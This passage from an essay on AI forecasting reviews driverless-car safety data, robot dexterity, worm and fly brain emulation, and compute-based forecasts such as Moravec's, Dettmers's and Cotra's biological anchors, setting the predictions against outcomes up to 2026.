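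Levy and Murnane argued that a computer can replace a person only if someone can both put the relevant information into a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules. The driver's turn seemed to fail both conditions. The driver takes in sights and sounds from the street and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, and cannot say how he combines them. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell."

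They did consider machines that learn. Their "inductive rules" included neural networks trained on past cases, which they thought suitable for predicting mortgage defaults or recognising a spoken name. But they placed the left turn in a harder group of tasks that, "at least today", nobody could express in rules of any kind. That group also included writing legal briefs, which language models now draft.

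The early evidence supported these arguments. In March 2004, the US Defense Department's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered less than eight miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. In 2007, six vehicles finished a course through a mock town with other traffic, after qualifying tests that included left turns across a stream of cars.

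Unlike a human driver, a driverless car can measure the distance and speed of an oncoming car directly, using lasers and radar. If that car is 90 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, it will arrive in six seconds, so a turn that takes four seconds leaves two to spare. If the other driver speeds up to 20 metres a second, the margin shrinks to half a second. The difficult part is predicting what the other driver will do. Networks learn to do this from recordings of a great many drivers, so nobody has to explain how drivers judge each other, just as nobody had to explain good shape to AlphaGo.

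Predicting what other road users would do remained difficult for years. Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* (2017) quotes John Leonard, an MIT specialist in self-driving vehicles, who put left turns "near the top of the list" of challenges. One reason was that drivers and pedestrians negotiate with subtle signals.

By then the optimists were missing the dates they had set. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a little over a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

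### Driverless taxis in 2026

Google's project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, sixteen years after Levy and Murnane's book. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and more than 300 million by late October, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026).

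Up to June, Waymo's cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
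| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

The first row includes manoeuvres other than left turns, but a car that turned left badly would be unlikely to produce a figure that low. The last row shows the smallest improvement, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines*, a study of earlier data, found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

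These are Waymo's figures about its own product, and some depend on an adjustment. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers, independently analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish how far their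 cars drive without a human driver.

By these measures, machines have matched human drivers, but only in the places and conditions where Waymo operates. Waymo operated in 15 US cities in October 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

People still help Waymo's cars remotely. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, or about one every 200 miles. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Rodney Brooks (2026), an MIT roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for whether driverless cars succeed or companies abandon them. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion in that same July-to-September quarter, on revenue of $372 million.

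Brooks had been too cautious himself. In 2018 he forecast that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. The cars do need remote help, which he could raise as an objection, but they stop for it only about four times per 100 rides, and some of those stops happen when the car is empty.

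### Brooks on hands

Brooks may have a stronger case about hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars investors are spending to train them. The companies building them mostly planned to train them on videos of people doing chores, or on recordings of people operating robots by remote control (teleoperation).

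His argument starts with the sense of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a woman picks up a match and lights it. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long.

Video does not record what the fingers feel, and most teleoperation systems record little of it. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades recording and compressing them, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch. He concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data, and that more of it will not produce dexterity.

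This is partly a complexity argument, since it starts from the intricacy of the hand. It is better than most because it also names a specific missing ingredient. Its weak point is the claim that touch is necessary. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, though much more slowly, so touch was helpful but not indispensable. For about two decades, surgeons stitched tissue by sight, using da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of touch.

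People who expect video and teleoperation to be enough can argue from such cases that if a person can do a job through a robot using only its camera images, those images contain enough information for the job, and a network might learn it from recordings. In 2023 Tony Zhao, Chelsea Finn and colleagues tried this with ALOHA, a pair of robot arms costing less than $20,000. With about ten minutes of demonstrations for each task and no touch sensors, the arms learned jobs such as slotting a battery into a remote control, and succeeded 80 to 90% of the time. The argument does not cover jobs that teleoperators cannot do, such as finding a key in a full pocket. The arms also practised on the same objects in the same place.

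### What robots can do with unfamiliar things

In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot in homes that were not in its training data. Its model, π0.5, had trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and on a much larger amount of other data. The robot could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. In the company's tests, a model trained on about 100 other homes did nearly as well as one trained in the test home. This counts against the idea that robots can only repeat what they have rehearsed, although the robot still made mistakes and putting dishes in a sink takes little dexterity.

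Robots' scores on shared tests were modest at the start of 2026. RoboChallenge tests entrants' programs on real robot arms, using a set of 30 tabletop tasks such as stacking bowls and arranging flowers. In January the leading model, Spirit v1.5, completed about half of its attempts, even though entrants could train on many demonstrations of each task. Scores were lower on longer chores. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which set 50 household tasks in simulated homes, scored 26% with partial credit. Robots have certainly improved since, so these figures are more useful as a baseline than as a limit.

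Robots were also slow. In early 2026 the Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the *Financial Times* that its humanoids were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes.

Brooks has made several checkable forecasts about robot hands. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. His newer forecast is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, which is harder to score because he set no test. In mid-2026 he retired his 2018 tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dated events were left and that many things had gone in unexpected directions. He still plans to review humanoids every January. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a shorter-term forecast that home humanoids in 2026 would be "all demo and very little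 product" (Marcus). Better laboratory results would not refute this forecast, because it concerns what people can buy.

### Why it took so long

Self-driving cars seem to have been delayed mostly because driving errors can do serious harm. In 2015, Google put a blind passenger in a car with no driver on a public road in Austin, five years before the Phoenix service opened. A demonstration like this shows that a car can drive, but provides little evidence about rare mistakes. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have a serious-injury crash about once every five million miles. A car that causes one every 100,000 miles would be about fifty times as dangerous as a human driver, but would probably look perfect on any demonstration drive.

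Proving safety also takes a long time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far cars must drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The US rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

Waymo passed that distance in 2026, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo stopped at a light. Its injury record is therefore more informative than its record on deaths.

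Errors matter less in folding socks than in driving, so they explain less of the delay in building robots that handle objects. They still add up over a long chore. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish fifty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. A walking humanoid can also hurt someone by falling over, and Brooks thinks today's designs are unsafe to be near when they walk.

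The price of hardware is a separate obstacle. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, quotes Brooks's argument that machines doing physical work cannot shrink as computer chips did. They might at best become four times smaller and four times cheaper, because they still have to lift the same loads. Price limits how many robots people will buy, but teleoperation suggests that it isn't the main reason robots lack skill. When a person can do a chore by remotely controlling a cheap pair of arms and a program cannot do it with the same arms, the arms are good enough for that chore and the problem is the control.

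That leaves complexity and lack of data, which are hard to separate because more complex skills usually take more data to learn. Simulation can supply some of the data. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand could solve a moderately scrambled Rubik's cube 60% of the time and the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. Real data is growing quickly too. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled, more than twice as many hours as the speech recogniser Parakeet was trained on. The predictions of Generalist's models kept improving as the data grew. Brooks was wrong about what data robots need if those trained this way become as deft as people without touch sensors, but right if they stop improving before they can do jobs that people do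 by feel, such as buttoning a shirt.

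## Simulating worms, flies and brains, 1986 to 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it gives the right outputs for the same internal reasons as the original. It calls a model that only gives the right outputs a simulation, although most people use that word for both. Chess programs bypassed nature's complexity by working differently from a person, and a robot can fold a shirt that way too, but an emulation of a worm's nervous system has to work the way the worm's does.

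### What a wiring map leaves out

Most attempts start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's nervous system, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. People and software then trace every neuron from slice to slice and mark the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another.

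The map shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strongly they act. Often it doesn't show whether they excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, so modellers must infer this from other evidence. It also misses chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. The worm *C. elegans* makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect neurons with no direct connection to the one that released them. The map shows the animal at a single moment, so it doesn't contain the rules by which experience changes the connections.

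In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how well the worm's wiring map predicts the signals between its neurons. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from the map's predictions, because many of them travelled outside the synapses.

### Forty years of the worm

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections between neurons and 2,000 contacts with muscle. They pieced the map together from several worms, and later studies found that up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another.

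Groups in Oregon, at Sony and in Hiroshima had started worm simulations by about 2004, according to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*. The best-known project, OpenWorm, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain (Asterisk, *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*). By early 2011 he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had gathered a team. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) listed reproducing the worm's behaviour in a variety of environments among the project's long-term goals.

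OpenWorm's virtual worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the model neurons to the body and not back, so the worm doesn't respond to what it touches or smells. A live worm can follow a scent, seek a comfortable temperature and learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, and had to estimate the rest from other animals. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) wrote in *c302* that the right level of detail "has yet to be determined".

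BAAIWorm, a model from Beijing published in 2024, sends signals both ways between its simulated brain and body. The body has 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food. However, the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and cannot learn. The researchers compared five model neurons with electrical recordings of real ones, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms. Other connection strengths might fit those recordings equally well, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the researchers found the worm's actual ones.

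More recordings would narrow the possibilities, but nobody has recorded even 90% of a worm's neurons at once. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results continues, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

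A strict test of an emulation would be to teach a worm something, copy its nervous system into a computer and see whether the copy remembers. Nobody has done this. But people have tried less hard than "forty years of failure" implies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposed the worm for a "first actual attempt" at explaining a whole brain from its molecules up.

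### Markram's ten years

The best-known forecast about brain simulation was optimistic. At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, Henry Markram, director of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, said of building a functioning artificial human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". Fildes, in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, also reported Markram's promise to send a hologram to the conference to talk if the project succeeded. A few years earlier, Markram had been far more cautious, saying in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime".

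In 2013 the European Commission backed Markram's plan as the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims, and in 2015 the project dissolved its three-person executive committee, which included Markram. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

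Markram had set a date, so his forecast is easy to score. "He did not succeed", Orbiter wrote when the ten years were up. Sceptics who thought the brain too complex to copy by 2019 were right, and for roughly the right reason. The main obstacle was a lack of measurements rather than computing power. Researchers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, using very simplified neurons, but they could not make such a network resemble any particular brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

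Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping all the neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Checking it took 33 person-years. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model by treating every neuron as the same simple device. Its voltage *v* obeys

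$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt}=g-(v-v_{\text{rest}})$$

where *v*_rest is −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a pulse and resets. Each pulse changes *g* in a receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. This change fades within a few milliseconds, so a single pulse has to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

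The 0.275 was the only number the researchers tuned. The rest came from the map, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier studies. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, those neurons activated a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

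The model also predicted that activating one type of taste neuron would suppress feeding, though earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weakly salty food. Experiments on live flies confirmed the prediction.

Of 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, but this figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to extend. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did, but so did 4 types that it had predicted wouldn't. It was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87%. Without this test, the model's overall hit rate falls to 84%. Finding 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm is better evidence for the model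 than either overall percentage.

Some of the errors came from what the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something activates them, so it cannot show what happens when one neuron stops another from inhibiting a third. It also leaves out hunger, learning and neuropeptides, and one of the cell types it got wrong seems to depend on neuropeptides.

### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company Eon Systems had connected this brain model to a simulated body, and that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Nemitz (2026) reported the claim that it was "a real copy" and not an agent trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*.

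Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared two days later and was much more modest. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then eats. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, but the brain model controls the legs only indirectly. A handful of its neurons, out of more than 1,000 that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, set the speed and direction and trigger behaviours such as grooming. Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and called the fly's vision "decorative" because it hardly influences behaviour.

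Neither document describes a test behind the 91%, which matches Shiu and colleagues' hit rate for a brain model without a body. Eon therefore showed that a connectome model can trigger and steer a few ready-made behaviours. This is an advance on a brain model alone but still far from copying an animal.

Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain model is right. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to make a simulated fly body walk and fly, without using a connectome. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body, using a trained network to translate between them. The result walked very realistically. One peer reviewer replied that this might not be pure nonsense, since worms and flies both need rhythmic signals to move. Another wanted the team to shuffle the worm's connectome and see whether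 the fly still walked. Shiu and colleagues had run that kind of check on their brain model, but Eon doesn't mention one in its account of the embodied fly.

A newer map, of a male fly, covers over 166,000 neurons. Unlike the map used for Eon's fly, it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026 programmers used it to play video games, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported on versions of Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code was public and found that most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained on a single music track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

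### If nobody can simulate a worm

People often argue that general AI must be far away because scientists cannot simulate a worm with 302 neurons. Big Think used the worm to support a narrower conclusion, that a comprehensive simulation of the human brain is not feasible in the near future. That conclusion is reasonable, because the missing measurements are harder to make in a human brain than in a worm.

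The argument applies to general AI only if general AI has to copy a brain, and the record counts heavily against that premise. Machines beat the world chess champion in 1997, beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 and predicted protein structures in 2020, all while nobody could simulate a worm. Anyone who had concluded from the failure to simulate a worm that these achievements were far away would have been wrong each time.

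A subtler version of the argument is that people who don't understand a worm's 302 neurons cannot understand intelligence well enough to build it. This assumes that building intelligence requires understanding it, but engineers trained networks to recognise photographs without knowing how the brain recognises them.

The worm may also be a poor guide to how hard larger brains are to simulate. The fly has over 400 times as many neurons, yet its brain model has made more successful predictions about unfamiliar neurons than the worm models described above. Most worm neurons seem to send graded signals instead of pulses, and the worm's constant bending makes its neurons hard to track under a microscope. Some of the difficulty may still carry over to larger brains. If 302 neurons can do so much, each may compute more than simple models assume, which would affect estimates of a brain's computing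 power.

The argument would hold if general AI needed some ability that engineers could get only by copying a nervous system. The best candidate is probably learning from little experience, since people still need far less language than machines do to become fluent. Slow progress on simulating the worm would be a good reason to expect a long wait if every other way of closing that gap failed, but nobody has shown that the other ways will fail.

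The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says in its online overview that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons is increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model and is on Eon's team, co-wrote the report, so this is partly an insider's forecast. If it comes true, anyone who took the lack of a faithful worm emulation as strong evidence that general AI is far off should expect general AI much sooner.

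## Turning the brain's complexity into a date, 1988 to 2026

Since the 1980s, forecasters have estimated the brain's operations per second, assumed that a machine needs about as many to do the same work, and used the trend in computer hardware to predict the year when people could afford one. The estimate puts a number on the complexity step. The assumption is a mild version of the necessity step, since the machine has to match the brain's amount of computation but not its wiring. Forecasters then calculate the delay from the hardware trend.

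### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children* began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because roboticists already had programs that did part of its job. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 calculations for each patch. That makes

$$10^{6}\times10\times100=10^{9}\ \text{calculations per second}$$

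Moravec estimated that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much computing as a retina, or 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10^14 after comparing the brain's weight with the retina's.

The hardware came early, if anything. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second by 2002, and a $700 graphics card did in 2017. No machine with human abilities resulted, so either the estimate was too low or something besides hardware was also missing.

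In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, of the research funder Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating the brain's computation. One method starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signal a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

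### A lower bound of 10^21

Five years earlier, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) had put forward about 10^21 as a *lower* bound. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected brain-level hardware by about 2020 and human-level AI by about 2030. Dettmers argued that Kurzweil treated neurons as simple switches. The branches that receive a neuron's input, called dendrites, can produce electrical spikes of their own, so a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network. His sum was

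$$8.6\times10^{10}\times200\times(10{,}000\times5)\times(5\times50\times5)\approx1.08\times10^{21}$$

The first two numbers are the number of neurons in the brain and 200 updates per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites, with 5 branches per dendrite. The two remaining fives are time steps, because a signal lingers in the cell.

Most of that total comes from multiplying things that a program could add. The calculation pairs every synapse with every branch, although each synapse sits on only one. It also pairs time steps with each other, although a program could keep a running total. And neurons in the cortex fire about once a second on average, so a program has little to update most of the time. Removing those three factors leaves 86 billion neurons times 10,000 synapses, or roughly 10^15, which is Carlsmith's figure. This does not prove that 10^15 is right, since dendrites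 do compute something. But the millionfold gap between the two estimates comes mainly from how people count operations, and better measurements of neurons would not close it.

A reader of the post suggested a check from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Dettmers's lower bound would leave only about seven erased bits for each operation, while an ordinary chip uses far more. The check is not decisive, because a computer may need many operations to imitate what a cell does in one low-energy chemical step.

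To get a date, Dettmers compared his figure with Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, which managed 0.58 × 10^15 operations a second on a test resembling practical work. His figure was 21 doublings higher. He reached 2037 "if one uses Moore's Law", 2053 with a doubling every 1.8 years, and 2078 with one every three years. The 2037 date requires a doubling every year, but Moore's law usually means every two, which gives 2057. He favoured a date after 2080 and thought even 2100 might be too early.

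Computing power for AI grew much faster than that. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the largest of 2025, averages more than 10^19 operations a second if it lasts a hundred days. That is about 20,000 times Tianhe-2's figure, or a doubling about every eight months, but still only a hundredth of Dettmers's estimate for the brain. The comparison with Tianhe-2 overstates the growth because the newer machines use less precise arithmetic. Much of the growth also came from companies buying many more chips, which a forecast based on the single fastest scientific computer could not capture.

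Dettmers knew the objection that aeroplanes do not copy birds. He granted that AI need not replicate every detail of the brain, but asked which details could be left out. He also argued that the brain uses so much energy that evolution must have optimised it heavily, and that it would be naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain performs. But a data centre is not under the same pressure to save energy, as Kokotajlo's point about compact brains implies.

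### A deep network for one neuron

A 2021 study seemed to support Dettmers. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained a network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The network needed five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron. Much of the difficulty therefore came from that receptor. Quanta Magazine's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Computationally Complex Is a Single Brain Neuron?*, contrasted such findings with the simple 1950s picture of the neuron that inspired artificial networks.

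The imitating network had about ten million weights. Running it a thousand times a second takes about 10^10 operations per second, and doing so for 86 billion neurons takes about 10^21, almost exactly Dettmers's figure. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same model neuron using a more suitable design with fewer than 10,000 weights, which lowers the total for the brain to about 10^18. Another design may need even less computation, so neither total is a lower bound.

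Imitating a device exactly can also take far more computation than the device itself performs. Predicting every voltage inside a pocket calculator might take millions of operations for each sum, even though the sum is a single operation. However, the network copied a simulation of a neuron, and a living neuron may do things the simulation leaves out.

### Six ways to borrow a number

An estimate of operations per second says how fast a computer must be to run a brain-like program, but not how much computation it takes to train one. The simplest way to fill the gap is to treat a person's childhood and youth as the training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

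$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is a biological anchor, a quantity taken from biology and used to estimate the training compute that general AI needs. GPT-3 used about a tenth of the anchor in 2020, and the largest training runs of 2025 used a hundred times the anchor.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, combined several anchors in a 2020 report that became the standard forecast of its time. She forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The figures in the table are approximate, and the first is the sum above, before any correction for machines learning less efficiently than people.

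| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 10^36 | 15% |
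| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems ever did | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The horizon matters because a network needs far more simulated experience for each thing it learns when feedback on its performance takes a day than when it is immediate.

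Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying about 10^25 operations a second, nearly all of them in tiny worms called nematodes, by roughly a billion years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews the criticisms of this number and tries to estimate it from energy use instead. Cotra's total covers only the animals, but anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate their environment.

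Cotra then asked when someone could afford such a training run, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account of the report on Astral Codex Ten, she thought general AI was more likely to emerge from many interacting projects than from one giant run, but kept the single run because it was a case she could calculate.

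### Small errors, compounded

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. In February 2026 Alexander reviewed the original forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He credited the report with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but thought its date of 2050 was about twenty years too late. He was judging that date against newer forecasts, because it is too early to test it directly.

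The table compares Cotra's yearly growth factors with later figures from the research group Epoch AI. A factor of 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

| Growth per year | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Combined | 2.4 | 10.7 |

(Alexander writes that Cotra expected a combined factor of 3.6, but that is Epoch's figure for computation alone. Her own three factors multiply to 2.4.)

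None of the differences in the first three rows looks alarming. Compounded over ten years, though, Cotra's factors multiply effective compute by about 5,500 and Epoch's by about 20 billion. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to general AI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 10^12. The time to cover it is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}2.37}\approx32\ \text{years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx12\ \text{years}$$

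That moves the date from 2052 to 2032, counting from 2020. The real model was more elaborate, but this calculation reproduces both its answer and the correction quite well. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's, and got 2030.

Alexander mainly blames the algorithmic term, and writes that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast "very close". But correcting only that term gives a date of 2036, and correcting only the other three gives 2038, so the error was spread more evenly than he suggests. The biggest error among those three was leaving out the length of training runs.

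Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 programmers could match AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet with 44 times less training computation, a gain of about 70% a year. She reduced this to about 30%, partly because she thought narrow tasks with clear scores were easier to optimise than general AI. Later research suggested the opposite, that algorithms improve slowly on tasks that are already easy and much faster at the frontier. Years earlier, the blogger nostalgebraist had noted that the evidence for this part of her model was thin, but only as an aside to a complaint about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra used single values for such quantities where she needed ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates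 as early as the ones many forecasters now think most likely.

### Whether the brain's number means anything

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in December 2021. He argued that forecasters can't infer how much computation an AI will need from how much a brain uses, because the two have different designs. Depending on its design, an AI might need far less computation than a brain, or it might fail on any computer that people could build. He thought the hard part was finding the design, and that no anchor could be used to predict how long that would take. He pointed to Moravec, whose calculation had implied human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky declined to name a year but expected general AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because people would keep looking for better designs if the current ones were slow to produce results.

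Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when it published Cotra's work, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report was a tool for informing a forecast and had never been presented as a complete forecast. He did not think the failure of earlier, cruder estimates undermined it much.

In his retrospective, Alexander partly supports both Cotra and Yudkowsky. No new design has displaced deep learning since 2020, so the years up to 2026 look more like the smooth growth Cotra described than the upheaval Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date now looks right. Alexander also defends the odd anchors. He says the very high and very low ones cancel out, and that the model gives almost the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

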